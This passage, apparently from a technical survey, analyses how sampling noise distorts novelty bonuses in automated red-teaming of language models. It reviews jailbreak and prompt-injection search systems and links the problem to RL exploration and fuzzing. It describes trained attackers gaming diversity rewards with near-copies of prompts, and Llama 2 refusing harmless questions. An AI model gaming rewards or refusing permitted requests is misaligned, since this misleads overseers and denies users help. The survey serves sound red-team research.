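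Sampling new responses would not correct a judge that makes the same mistake each time. Hong and colleagues' paper includes examples from Llama 2 that show how large such mistakes can be. Asked "if I could be a doctor, what would it be?", the model answered that a language model cannot become a doctor. The classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. It gave 88% to a reply explaining that a question about a Chinese cook made no sense, and 51% to one that called college football "not a valid or safe sport". These replies are odd or unhelpful, but they are not toxic in any ordinary sense. The count of 196 successful prompts against Llama 2 depends on this classifier, so some of those prompts may exploit weaknesses in the judge rather than in Llama 2.

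All four Llama 2 replies in the main text thank the user for the question, continue with "However, I must", and then object to the question. This may be because the team had given the model standing instructions to explain why a question makes no sense instead of answering it. Measuring novelty on the prompts gives four different findings, while measuring it on the kind of response would probably give one, which a person reading the transcripts would recognize as a false alarm.

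### What later systems compare

Later systems have mostly continued to measure novelty on prompts, but have tried to capture something more meaningful than wording. Beutel and colleagues rewarded each attack for its distance from the most similar of the attacker's earlier attempts at the same goal. They measured this distance after removing the part of the embedding that reflects the goal, which left mostly style. Their attackers had a success rate of 0.79 and a style diversity of 0.48, compared with a diversity of 0.21 for the curiosity reward. They also penalized length, because an attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text.

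They multiplied the novelty reward by the success score, whereas Hong and colleagues added the two. An attack therefore gets no novelty reward when it fails, and randomness in the target's responses determines when it gets one. For example, an attack that works in one out of five draws gets the full novelty reward about one time in five. This makes training less steady, but it does not favour erratic prompts.

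Two systems address the rewording problem. *PIPETTE* (2026) tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In its experiments, attackers could satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies, and their estimated coverage of unseen attacks stopped improving during training. *PIPETTE* keeps a dictionary of the strategies behind successful attacks and rewards new attacks that it does not yet cover. An attack enters the dictionary once it succeeds, so a lucky success can make a weak strategy look covered. *CoFiBreak* (2026), which trains attackers to hold conversations of several turns, rewards variety in strategy and meaning. It removes the harmful intent from its embeddings before comparing them, because that intent otherwise dominates the similarity between attacks.

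Some methods that appear to measure novelty only on the prompt also reward rare behaviour by the target. Chen and colleagues reward novelty in the prompt's wording, meaning and topics, but their main reward is for disagreements between the target and a separate safety model, such as the target refusing a request that the safety model considers harmless. They weight each kind of disagreement by how rare it is in the current batch. If one prompt in a batch of 100 triggers an unnecessary refusal, its weight is 100, while if 50 do, each has a weight of 2. This works like a count-based bonus on the target's behaviour, so a chance refusal can earn a very large reward.

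*CALM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats the target as a random function, but its prediction-error bonus uses only the tokens of the prompt. Noise affects the results instead. In one task, the attacker tries to make the target name US senators, and the coverage score reflects how many of the names have appeared, so one random response is enough to add a name.

Other systems sort attacks into a grid and keep the highest-scoring one in each cell. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) defines its cells by the prompt's strategy, encoding and length. The target's response affects only the score, which comes from a simple search for refusal phrases. In a manual check of 50 responses, the search misjudged about 12%, mostly ambiguous replies that it scored as refusals.

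*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of 625 cells based on how indirect a prompt is and how much authority its writer claims. The definitions assign cells by the prompt, although one diagram suggests that the response determines the cell. For GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of the 227 filled cells contained a harmful result, and these were mixed irregularly with safe cells. Munshi and colleagues concluded that small changes to a prompt can flip the model between safe and harmful behaviour.

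Sampling noise could produce much of this pattern. The target ran at temperature 0.7, and the search had a budget of 15,000 queries for 15,000 rounds, or about one response per prompt. If every prompt had a 64% chance of a harmful response, a map of single responses would also show harmful cells scattered among safe ones. Chance alone would not explain why harmful cells clustered in one corner and along one edge, so part of the structure is probably real. Running the stored prompts from a few dozen neighbouring cells several times each would show how much of it is real.

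*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measures novelty on both the prompt and the response. Its method sorts attacks by 11 styles and 14 categories of harm, which gives 154 cells. A judge determines the style from the prompt alone and the category from the prompt and one sampled response. The same prompt can therefore land in different cells on different tries, and each new cell raises the coverage score. The method filled 96% to 98% of the cells on three target models, compared with 74% to 80% for the best competing trained attacker.

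They checked these results by having a different model relabel the styles, and their method stayed ahead. This was a useful test of the style labels, but it reused the original responses and toxicity scores. A tester who uses such a grid can measure the remaining noise by sending one prompt 20 times and counting the cells that the responses fill. If they fill three, a coverage score of 30 cells could come from ten prompts.

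| System | What its novelty measure compares | Where a single response still matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Wording and meaning of the prompt | Which prompts enter the diversity score |
| Beutel and colleagues | Style of the attack | Whether a new attack earns its novelty reward |
| *CALM* | Tokens of the prompt | Which names count as covered |
| Chen and colleagues | Wording, meaning and topic of the prompt | The extra weight for rare disagreements |
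| *CoFiBreak* | Strategy and meaning of the attack | Whether the attack counts as a success |
| *PIPETTE* | Strategy of the attack | Which strategies enter the dictionary |
| *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* | Strategy, encoding and length of the prompt | Which prompt each cell keeps |
| Munshi and colleagues | Indirectness and claimed authority of the prompt | Which prompt each cell keeps |
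| Wang and colleagues | Style of the prompt, and category of harm in the prompt and response | Which cell a prompt enters, and whether it stays there |

Most of these systems therefore avoid the pure form of the noisy-TV problem, in which the bonus itself rewards random responses. Testers are most exposed to it when they reward new behaviour directly, for example by counting the different actions an agent takes. Otherwise, noise enters the search mainly through the success test.

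*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports novelty and reproducibility separately. It measures novelty as distance from known seed prompts and public benchmark attacks, and reproducibility as whether a failure occurs again in independent trials. The seed prompts and benchmark attacks exist before the search starts, so a lucky success during the run cannot change what later findings are compared with. However, two findings that are far from anything known can still be near-copies of each other.

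A tester can also combine a prompt-level bonus with a distribution-level check. With a budget of 15,000 queries, sampling ten responses to every prompt would limit the search to 1,500 prompts. The tester could instead send 10,000 prompts once each, guided by a prompt-level bonus. If 5% of them appear to succeed, the remaining 5,000 queries are enough to send each of those 500 prompts ten more times. A prompt would then count as a new kind of failure only if its mixture of responses differed from those already stored by more than the noise floor. None of the work described here tests this combination, and it would miss most failures that occur in only one or two responses out of a hundred. But it would cover more than six times as many prompts as full sampling and stop the tester from recording a new finding every time a customer rewords the same question to the airline's chatbot.

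## Bonuses based on counts and on similarity

Count-based and similarity-based bonuses both compare a new response with a record of old ones. Counting requires the tester to sort responses into bins, such as "promises a refund" or "offers a voucher", but measuring similarity as a distance between responses does not. Sampling noise can inflate either bonus, but in different ways.

### Where the square root comes from

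The standard count-based bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the outcome has occurred and β sets the value of novelty relative to success. The bonus is β for the first occurrence, β/2 for the fourth and β/10 for the hundredth.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, explain the square root with a method that adds β/√N to the value of an action in a given situation, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action there. Uncertainty about an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is large when the agent knows little about an action's effects and shrinks as it tries the action more often.

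In that method, N counts what the agent did. The equivalent in red teaming is the number of times the search has sent a prompt. If a prompt causes a failure 30% of the time, the standard error of its measured failure rate is about 9 percentage points after 25 responses and just under 5 after 100. A bonus of 1/√N on the prompt also halves between 25 and 100 responses, however varied the responses are. A bonus that counts the responses in each bin lacks this justification, because a bin can be almost empty when the tester already knows the prompt's failure rate quite well.

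Counting prompts is difficult because a search rarely sends exactly the same text twice. The tester can instead count groups of prompts, such as all those that use one attack strategy. The tester can also count outcomes, as Mishra and colleagues did with company rules, but the amount of noise in the counts then depends on the number of possible outcomes.

### How one prompt opens 95 bins

Suppose a prompt's responses fall evenly into 1,000 bins. The chance that a given bin is still empty after 100 repeats is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5%, so the responses land in about 95 different bins. If a prompt always gets the same response, they all land in one. With β set to 1, the total bonus over 100 repeats is about 99 for the noisy prompt and about 19 for the deterministic one. A search trained on this bonus would learn to keep sending the noisy prompt.

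| Equally likely outcomes | Bins opened by 100 repeats | Chance that the next repeat opens another | Repeats before the bonus falls to about 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 | 8 | Almost 0 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90% | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 99.99% | 100 million |

After n repeats of a prompt with K equally likely outcomes, each bin holds about n/K responses, so the next bonus is about √(K/n). The last column follows from this formula. With eight outcomes, the noise distorts the early part of a search and then fades, but with a thousand it would last longer than the 15,000 queries that Munshi and colleagues had for their whole search.

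A thousand bins is a realistic number, since ten yes-or-no descriptors already make 1,024. If each different text has its own bin, the number has no practical limit. In the Thinking Machines experiment, repeatedly sending one question about Richard Feynman would have opened 80 bins, even at temperature 0.

Real responses do not spread evenly across bins. The common kinds fill their bins quickly, while a long tail of rare ones continues to produce bonuses. The share of responses that are alone in their bins is roughly the chance that the next response will open a new bin, so a tester can use it to estimate how much of the tail remains. In the example with 1,000 bins, about 91 of the 100 responses would be alone.

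With eight outcomes, a bonus of 1/N falls to 0.1 after 80 repeats, while a bonus of 1/√N takes 800. But the first response in any bin earns the full bonus under either formula, so switching to 1/N makes little difference while most bins are empty. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof that bonuses shrinking as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal learning, because the agent explores too little.

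### Pseudo-counts

Ordinary counts are useless when outcomes almost never repeat exactly, as with video game screens. Bellemare and colleagues replaced these counts with pseudo-counts calculated from a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome and updates those probabilities after each observation.

Let ρ be the probability of an outcome before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model were simply counting, ρ would equal N/n, where n is the total number of observations, and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

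N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose a model gives a standard refusal a probability of 0.200, which rises to 0.208 after one more refusal. The pseudo-count is 0.200 × 0.792 / 0.008, or about 20. If the probability of an odd reply about a medical certificate rises from 0.001 to 0.011, its pseudo-count is about 0.1. Bellemare and colleagues add 0.01 to the count and take the inverse square root. Before multiplication by β, the bonus is 0.22 for the refusal and 3.0 for the odd reply.

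They tested the idea on the game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The cars are in different places at each crossing, so the model had to recognise different crossings as similar. The pseudo-count was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the true number of crossings, but stayed well below it. In Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents scored close to zero, an agent with this bonus learned to reach 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues replaced the simple density model with a neural network and improved the results on several hard games.

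*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) approximates the pseudo-count as 1/(e^PG − 1), where the prediction gain PG is the rise in the logarithm of an outcome's probability after the model is updated on it. The bonus therefore depends on how much the model changes, not on how improbable the outcome was. If a response contains a random booking number, and the model already treats that part of the text as random, another number barely changes the model, so the pseudo-count is large and the bonus is small.

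Whether this happens depends on the model. A model that keeps a separate tally for each outcome reproduces ordinary counts exactly, so the noisy prompt would open its 95 bins again. A neural network trained on text would probably fall somewhere in between, because training on a response raises the probability of both that response and similar ones. None of the red-teaming systems described earlier uses pseudo-counts on responses, and it is hard to predict from the games how pseudo-counts would perform in red-teaming.

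### When every outcome is unique

Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* that a count can fail completely. They also tested three exploration methods that count how often a state has occurred in the current episode, meaning one attempt at the task. The methods' designers had added this count as a rule of thumb, but without it all three methods failed to learn on a simple grid-world task.

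NovelD, one of the methods, also failed on a set of dungeon tasks called MiniHack. The screen includes a time counter, so no two observations in an episode are the same. Each observation's count therefore stays at 1, and every step earns the same bonus.

Counting selected features made the method work again on some tasks, but no single feature worked on all of them. Counting the agent's positions worked very well on the nine navigation tasks but failed on all seven tasks that required a skill, such as using a magical object. Counting the game's text messages produced the opposite pattern.

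A clock is predictable, so this experiment tests the effect of irrelevant detail rather than random noise. Both affect a count in the same way, and an agent that handles bookings produces plenty of both. Reference numbers, timestamps and the order of search results can each make a response unique. Removing these details before sorting responses into bins requires no extra queries.

Henaff and colleagues' own method, E3B, replaces the count with a distance-like measure. It turns each state into a list of numbers φ and calculates

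b = φᵀC⁻¹φ

where C sums up the states already visited in the episode (with a small constant added so that C has an inverse). The bonus is small in directions where the agent has already seen a lot of variation and large in directions where it has seen little. If φ merely records which of several separate bins a state belongs to, the formula reduces to 1/N. To learn φ, they trained a network to work out which action connected two consecutive states, so that φ would drop details that do not help with this. E3B did best overall on the 16 tasks without anyone choosing features for it. A benchmark described in the next section includes this method.

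A count also needs a rule for when to reset to zero. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared counts kept over the whole of training with counts that reset at each episode. On one unchanging map, an agent using the whole-training count of positions earned a reward of 0.99. With ten maps in rotation, it earned only 0.02, because visiting the top-left corner of one map gives no information about another, while an agent using the episodic count earned 0.78. The order reversed on a single map with many dead ends, where the agent earned 0.96 with the whole-training count and 0.10 with the episodic count, which kept giving bonuses for the same dead ends.

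A chatbot under test is more like the single map, since the same model answers in every conversation. A count that restarts with each conversation would reward the search again each time the chatbot invented the same fee in a new conversation.

### How fuzzers discount unstable coverage

Software testers have a practical remedy for a similar problem. A fuzzer feeds a program many altered inputs to try to crash it. The open-source fuzzer AFL++ records which edges each input reaches, where an edge is a step from one block of code to the next. When an altered input reaches a new edge, AFL++ saves that input and alters it further, so new edges work much like empty bins.

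Some programs take different paths when run repeatedly on the same input, for instance because several threads run at once or a database query generates a random number. An edge can then look new even though the change to the input didn't cause it. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* warns that the fuzzer will have trouble distinguishing meaningful effects from "phantom" ones.

AFL++ deals with this by calibrating every find, following steps in Zalewski's *afl fuzz run*, one of the program's source files. It runs the same input several more times and compares the edges with those of the first run. If any edges differ, it marks them as variable and records them as fully discovered, so they can no longer count as new. It then adds more calibration runs and labels the input as variable, but keeps it.

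A target's stability score is the share of its edges that behave consistently. AFL++'s *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* describes a score above 90% as usually fine and one above 80% as acceptable. It recommends improving the stability of targets below those levels, though fuzzing can still find bugs in a target that scores just above 20%.

Testers can also exclude unstable code from the record altogether, but AFL++'s *best practices* advise doing so only for code that does not process the input. Testing a target with 90% stability and all its edges recorded is better than testing a perfectly stable one with a tenth of its edges excluded, because instability hides an edge only part of the time.

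Copying AFL++'s rule would not work on a language model. Most ordinary programs score 100% on stability, so the fuzzer loses very little by ignoring variable edges. With a chatbot, almost any kind of response may appear in one run and not in the next. Ignoring every response that varies would discard the dangerous advice that appears 2% of the time.

When a response falls in a new bin, a tester could instead check whether the prompt used before the latest change can also produce it. Suppose the search changes "a refund" to "my money back", and the chatbot offers a voucher for the first time. The tester sends the original wording ten more times. If a voucher turns up there too, the new wording earns no novelty bonus, but the tester still records the response as a possible failure. With eight equally likely kinds of response, a voucher would turn up within ten repeats 74% of the time and within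 twenty 93% of the time. With 1,000 equally likely kinds, it would turn up within ten repeats only 1% of the time, so this check needs coarse bins.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing*, studied varying responses in web services. They used the fuzzer EvoMaster to generate tests for 36 services and ran the tests 100 times on each of two computers. In 31 of the services, some tests failed even though the same requests had produced the expected response during fuzzing.

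Many of the causes were trivial. Error messages contained memory addresses, or listed the same problems in a different order. On two services, 1,081 tests failed because they expected a message in the language of the computer that had generated them. Such tests can fail every time on another computer, so repeating them there a hundred times would not reveal any variation. A tester who runs all the repeats of a prompt on one server in one afternoon could miss variation for the same reason.

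Their tool, FlakyCatch, runs each test once more, compares the two responses field by field, and switches off only the checks on fields that changed. A value that can vary may happen to stay the same in one rerun, so the tool also looks for patterns typical of timestamps and random identifiers. When EvoMaster had access to the source code, FlakyCatch lowered the failure rate in 18 of the 31 services, though the drop was statistically significant in only eight. The failure rate rose in a few services.

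FlakyCatch works on finished tests, so the study does not show how the same treatment would affect a search in progress. It does suggest that a red-teaming pipeline should remove fields that vary for trivial reasons before using queries on repeats.

### How noise adds to a distance

Similarity-based bonuses have no bins to open, but noise inflates them in a way that a short calculation makes exact. Let x be the embedding of one response. We can write it as x = μ + e, where μ is the average embedding of all the responses the prompt could draw, and e is the random part, which averages zero. The noise variance σ² is the average squared length of e. For one response to prompt A and one to prompt B, the expected squared distance is

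E|x_A − x_B|² = |μ_A − μ_B|² + σ_A² + σ_B²

The first term is the true squared distance between the prompts' average responses. Both noise variances add to it in full because the two random parts are independent and do not cancel out on average.

Suppose the airline's chatbot answers a question about missed flights erratically, with a noise variance of 0.20. Sending the same question again gives a true distance of zero and an expected score of 0 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The search then finds a new question, about lost luggage, that gets a stable and different answer. If its true squared distance from an earlier prompt is 0.15 and both noise variances are 0.02, its expected score is 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.19, less than half the score for repeating the old question.

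The repeat test gives the noise variance σ² directly, because the average squared distance between two responses to the same prompt is 2σ². Many pipelines use embeddings of length 1 and compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For these embeddings, σ² equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between repeats. A noise variance of 0.20 therefore means an average similarity of 0.80, which might not look alarming in a log.

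To correct the score, the tester draws n responses to each prompt and compares their averages. Averaging divides each noise variance by n, and the tester can then estimate and subtract what remains:

corrected squared distance = |x̄_A − x̄_B|² − s_A²/n − s_B²/n

Here x̄ is the average embedding of the n responses. The sample variance s² is the sum of their squared distances from that average, divided by n − 1. With ten responses per prompt, a second batch for the missed-flight question scores an average of 0.04 before the subtraction and zero after it. The luggage question scores 0.154 before and 0.15 after.

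About half of the corrected scores for a repeated prompt will be negative. They should stay negative in any average, because rounding them up to zero would bring back part of the bias. Rescaling the averaged embeddings to length 1 would also make the subtraction incorrect.

The correction removes the noise from the average score but not from individual scores. If the noise in the missed-flight answers were spread evenly over 20 directions, the corrected scores for repeats would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The highest of a hundred repeats would score about 0.04 by luck, and a search keeps its highest scores. The bonus therefore still needs a threshold, which the tester can set by applying the corrected formula to repeated batches from the same prompt.

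### Changes in spread

Two prompts can have the same average response even when their individual responses differ greatly. Suppose we score a refusal by the chatbot as −1, a voucher as 0 and a full refund as +1. If one wording always produces a voucher, and another produces a refusal half the time and a full refund the other half, both average zero. The corrected distance between them is therefore zero, although the second wording exposes a serious fault.

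Energy distance detects this difference. It is twice the average distance between a response to prompt A and a response to prompt B, minus the average distance between two responses to A, minus the average distance between two responses to B. In the example, every response to the second wording is a distance of 1 from a voucher. Two responses to the second wording are the same half the time and a distance of 2 apart otherwise, so their average distance is 1. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 1 − 0 − 1 = 1. In general, it is zero only when the two prompts produce the same mixture of responses.

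The distances must not be squared, because the formula would then give twice the squared distance between the averages, which again does not depend on the difference in spread.

Energy distance also needs a threshold, but it requires no more queries than the correction above, because ten responses to each prompt give 100 pairs between the prompts and 45 within each. The within-prompt averages should leave out the comparison of each response with itself. Those zeros would make the averages 10% too small, and a repeated prompt would then appear to differ from itself.

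### What happens as the history grows

A similarity-based bonus also depends on which earlier outcomes the new one is compared with. Hong and colleagues' curiosity reward averages over all earlier prompts. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this average changes less with each new prompt as the history grows. In its example, an attacker writes t prompts and then a near copy of the last one. The copy adds one very close neighbour to the average, which lowers the reward by at most about 2/(t + 1). After 10,000 prompts, that is 0.0002 on a scale from −1 to 1.

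An attacker that finds one unusual prompt can therefore write near copies of it and get almost the same high reward each time. This happens even when the target isn't random, because both rewards compare only prompts. Zhao and colleagues plotted the prompts from their training runs and found that those written for the older reward spread mainly in one direction.

Their remedy is to compare each prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours. Once a prompt has 16 near copies, all its nearest neighbours are near copies, and the reward drops almost to its minimum. Adding this change to the older reward improved every diversity measure in their comparison. For instance, a score for variety of meaning rose from 0.083 to 0.102 at similar success rates.

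The evidence for using 16 neighbours is weaker. In DiveR-CT, comparing with the whole history scored 0.896 for variety of wording, comparing with a single neighbour scored 0.899, and comparing with 16 neighbours scored 0.964. Each result comes from three training runs, and the spread between runs was as large as 0.07.

The remedy works because near copies of a prompt land close together. Responses to a noisy prompt are scattered, so a bonus based on the distance to their nearest neighbours would fade extremely slowly. If they are scattered through a space with d dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 2^d times as many responses, because halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2^d. That is twice as many responses in one dimension, about a thousand times as many in ten and about a million times as many in twenty. Here d is the number of independent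 ways the responses vary, which is usually much smaller than the length of the embedding.

Comparing averages of ten responses, rather than single responses, makes the distances between repeats about 3.2 times shorter. In ten dimensions, a search that stored single responses would need 100,000 times as many of them to shorten its nearest-neighbour distances by the same factor. A nearest-neighbour bonus on responses should therefore compare averaged responses and subtract the remaining variance.

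### Signs in the logs

AFL++ logs the number of inputs with variable behaviour and the number of unstable edges alongside its finds. A red-teaming pipeline can similarly store the prompt, bin, bonus and distance to the nearest earlier prompt for every query, plus the noise variance for repeated prompts. The following patterns suggest that a bonus is rewarding noise or has stopped working.

| Bonus | Sign in the log | Likely cause | Remedy |
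|---|---|---|---|
| Count | New bins keep opening while the search sends near copies of a few prompts | Random responses are filling empty bins | Merge bins, and repeat the previous prompt before paying for a new one |
| Count | Most bins hold a single response after thousands of queries | A timestamp, an identifier or too many descriptors make each response unique | Remove the changing fields and count fewer features |
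| Similarity | The prompts with the highest bonuses also have the highest noise variance | The noise variances are adding to the distance | Average several responses and subtract the remaining variance |
| Similarity | Prompts become more alike, but the distance to the nearest earlier response stays level | Single responses are too scattered to fill the space around a prompt | Compare averaged responses |
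| Similarity | Near copies of one unusual prompt earn an almost constant bonus | The average over a long history has gone flat | Compare with the nearest neighbours only |

Some of these patterns can also occur because the target really is so sensitive to wording that small changes to a prompt produce new behaviour. To check this, the tester can take the 100 steps with the highest bonuses and, for each one, send both the altered prompt and the one before it ten more times. The bonus for each response is then recalculated against the record of earlier outcomes, frozen as it stood at that step. This takes 2,000 queries. Both prompts need fresh responses because a step chosen for its high bonus probably got part of that bonus by chance. If the altered prompts average 0.40 and the unaltered ones average 0.38, the changes in wording account for only about a twentieth of the bonus.

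## Bonuses based on prediction error, and versions that discount noise

A prediction-error bonus measures how far each response is from a trained predictor's forecast, rather than from a record of old responses. Even the best possible predictor makes errors on a prompt whose responses vary randomly, and these errors can be large enough to dominate the search.

### Why a perfect predictor still makes errors

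Let y be the judge's verdict on one response, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let p be the prompt's true failure rate. If the predictor forecasts q, its expected squared error is

E(y − q)² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)

The term (p − q)² is the predictor's own error, which falls toward zero as the predictor trains on more responses. The term p(1 − p) is the noise in the verdict, which more data does not reduce. If the predictor forecasts an embedding instead of a verdict, the noise term is the noise variance σ².

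Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, split the predictor's own error into bias and variance. Bias is the error the model would make on average across all the training data it might have seen, and variance is the part that depends on the data it did see. They argue that a curious agent should seek high variance, because more experience will reduce it. But the agent observes only the total error, which can be large because of noise or bias alone.

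Suppose a search has sent two prompts 50 times each. One fails half the time and the other 2% of the time.

| After 50 responses | Fails half the time | Fails 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's own squared error | 0.005 | 0.0004 |
| Noise in the verdict | 0.25 | 0.0196 |
| Average bonus | 0.255 | 0.020 |
| Expected information from one more response | 0.0095 nats | 0.0088 nats |

The bonus for the coin-flip prompt is about 13 times as large, although the tester would learn almost equally little from one more response to either prompt. The last row measures how much we should learn about the failure rate from the next verdict, if every rate was equally likely at the start. It is measured in nats, a unit of information; the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats. The first response to an unknown prompt should provide 0.19 nats, and by the fiftieth this has fallen to about 0.01,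 while the bonus has hardly fallen.

Another common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the actual outcome. This measure narrows the gap between the two prompts to about seven to one, but the search would still keep choosing the coin-flip prompt.

A prediction-error bonus still draws the search toward random outcomes when the search is also rewarded for causing failures. Suppose the search adds the failure rate to four times the bonus. Once the predictor is as accurate as it can be, a prompt that always fails scores 1 + 0 = 1, while a prompt that fails 62.5% of the time scores 0.625 + 4 × 0.234, or about 1.56. With any weight above 1 on the bonus, the highest score goes to a prompt that fails only some of the time.

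In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues list other sources of lasting error besides random responses, including missing information, a model too limited for the task and training that fails to find the best solution. All of these can arise in red teaming. If the airline's chatbot looks up seats before it answers, a predictor that sees only the customer's question can't predict answers that depend on which seats are available. A small predictor will also fail to predict a large model's exact wording, even if the target runs at temperature 0. Predicting a coarser result, such as the verdict or the company rule that the response breaks, reduces these errors.

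### Predicting only what the agent can affect

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues tried to remove irrelevant randomness before calculating the error. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict where each leaf will go, so it stays curious about the leaves even though they neither respond to it nor affect it.

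One method trains two models. An inverse model learns to turn images into lists of features and uses the features from before and after an action to predict which action the agent took. A forward model uses the earlier features and the action to predict the later features, and its squared error is the bonus. Moving leaves don't help predict the agent's action, so the inverse model's training does not favor including them in the features. The method is meant to keep things the agent controls, as well as things it cannot control that affect it, such as another vehicle.

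In red teaming, the action is the prompt, so the inverse model would predict the prompt from the response. It could learn to ignore a random booking number, which doesn't help identify the prompt. But it would need to recognise answers about missed flights, and those answers vary at random between refunds, vouchers and invented fees. The inverse model can recognise the topic and still keep these differences, because its training doesn't penalise keeping them. The forward model cannot predict the differences, so they keep producing a bonus.

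The filter can also remove too much. Burda and colleagues warn that these features may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately affect. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of its responses whatever the question, the advice doesn't help an inverse model infer the question, so the model could discard the failure that the tester wants to find.

Burda and colleagues tested the filter in their noisy-TV maze. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents with no curiosity bonus never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time.

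The television drastically slowed learning, both with Pathak and colleagues' features and with features from a network with fixed random weights. The paper's curves each average three runs by default. The experiment measured the delay in learning through the reward from the goal, but did not measure how long the agents watched the television. A similar delay in red teaming would use up queries, even if the search eventually recovered.

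### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues then tried to remove the randomness from the prediction task. In random network distillation, a network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, and its squared error is the bonus. The first network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the second has nothing random to predict. The second network can also have a design capable of copying the first, so a lack of capacity need not cause errors.

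"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tested whether prediction error measures novelty by training its predictor network on a mixture of handwritten zeros and examples of one other digit. The network's error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. In Montezuma's Revenge, the paper's best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms.

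The method doesn't reward an outcome for being unpredictable, but it still rewards outcomes that look new. If a chatbot gives eight kinds of answer and the search observes only the kind, the second network soon learns all eight and the bonus fades. With television static, every image is new, so the second network has to match the fixed network's output on an almost endless range of images, and its error may stay high for the whole search.

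Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, saw this difference in a small maze. Random network distillation worked well when obstacles moved at random. It did worse when random pixels covered the agent's view in a quarter of frames, and it did badly when the agent could produce those pixels by standing still. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a similar weakness in a grid of rooms, where the method explored well until they added a noisy television that the agent could switch on.

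Applying the method to the full text of responses would therefore cause the same problem as giving each text its own bin. If a tester applied it to prompts instead, it would have the same strengths and weaknesses as any other prompt-level bonus.

### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues left the noise in the prediction error and subtracted an estimate of it. Their aleatoric mapping agents use a network with two outputs, the average next observation μ̂ and its variance v. The bonus for an actual observation s is

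(s − μ̂)² − ηv

added up over every part of the observation, where η sets how much noise to subtract. On a coin toss, a trained network with η set to 1 would predict a variance of 0.25 and subtract it from an average error of 0.25, which leaves nothing.

The network learns the variance v by minimising (s − μ̂)²/v + λ log v. Predicting a larger variance makes the first term smaller but the second larger. For a given average squared error, the best v is that error divided by λ, so when λ is 1 the best v equals the average squared error.

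In the grid of rooms, they set λ to 0.1 and cut off negative bonuses at zero. By the same formula, a fully trained network would then predict ten times the average error, so the agent would earn a bonus only for errors larger than that. In one comparison with the television on, an agent found 92 new states with λ at 0.1 but only 5 with λ at 1.

With suitable settings, the agents explored the grid almost as well with the television as without it. The researchers then added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with random photographs. Their method kept exploring, but inverse-dynamics curiosity, random network distillation and ensemble disagreement (described below) were vulnerable to the trap.

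They also found a natural trap in Bank Heist, a game in which the player drives through mazes and robs banks. The banks move at random whenever the car enters or leaves a maze, and its dynamite explosions are hard to predict. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite. In five runs with noise subtraction, the agent explored well in two, explored extremely well in two, and stopped exploring in one.

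The network has to learn both the average and the variance before the subtraction works, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where accuracy matters most for a search. The variance output also learns from the total error, so it can count anything the network fails to learn as noise. A prompt that causes failures through a complicated but regular mechanism could then lose its bonus.

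A tester can avoid learning the variance by sending the prompt twice. If the predictor forecasts q before seeing either verdict, the tester can replace the squared error with

(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)

The random parts of two independent responses cancel on average, so the expected product of the two errors is (p − q)², which is the square of the predictor's own error. For a coin-flip prompt with a correct forecast of 0.5, each product is either +0.25 or −0.25, and the average is zero. If the predictor expected a failure rate of 5% and the true rate is 50%, the average is about 0.20. The same method works for embeddings if the tester multiplies the two errors in each dimension and sums the products.

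As with the corrected distance, the tester should keep the negative values. Individual results also vary a lot. For the coin-flip prompt, the standard deviation is 0.25 with two responses and about 0.04 with ten, if the tester averages over all 45 pairs. Two responses may be enough for training, where many results average out, but a tester who used them to pick the prompt with the highest bonus would mostly select pairs that scored high by chance.

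This correction does little to help find rare failures. If the predictor expects no failures and the true rate is 2%, the average bonus is 0.0004, about 500 times smaller than in the 50% example. A search for rare failures has to rely on the success reward or on a bonus for uncertainty about low rates.

### Disagreement and information gain

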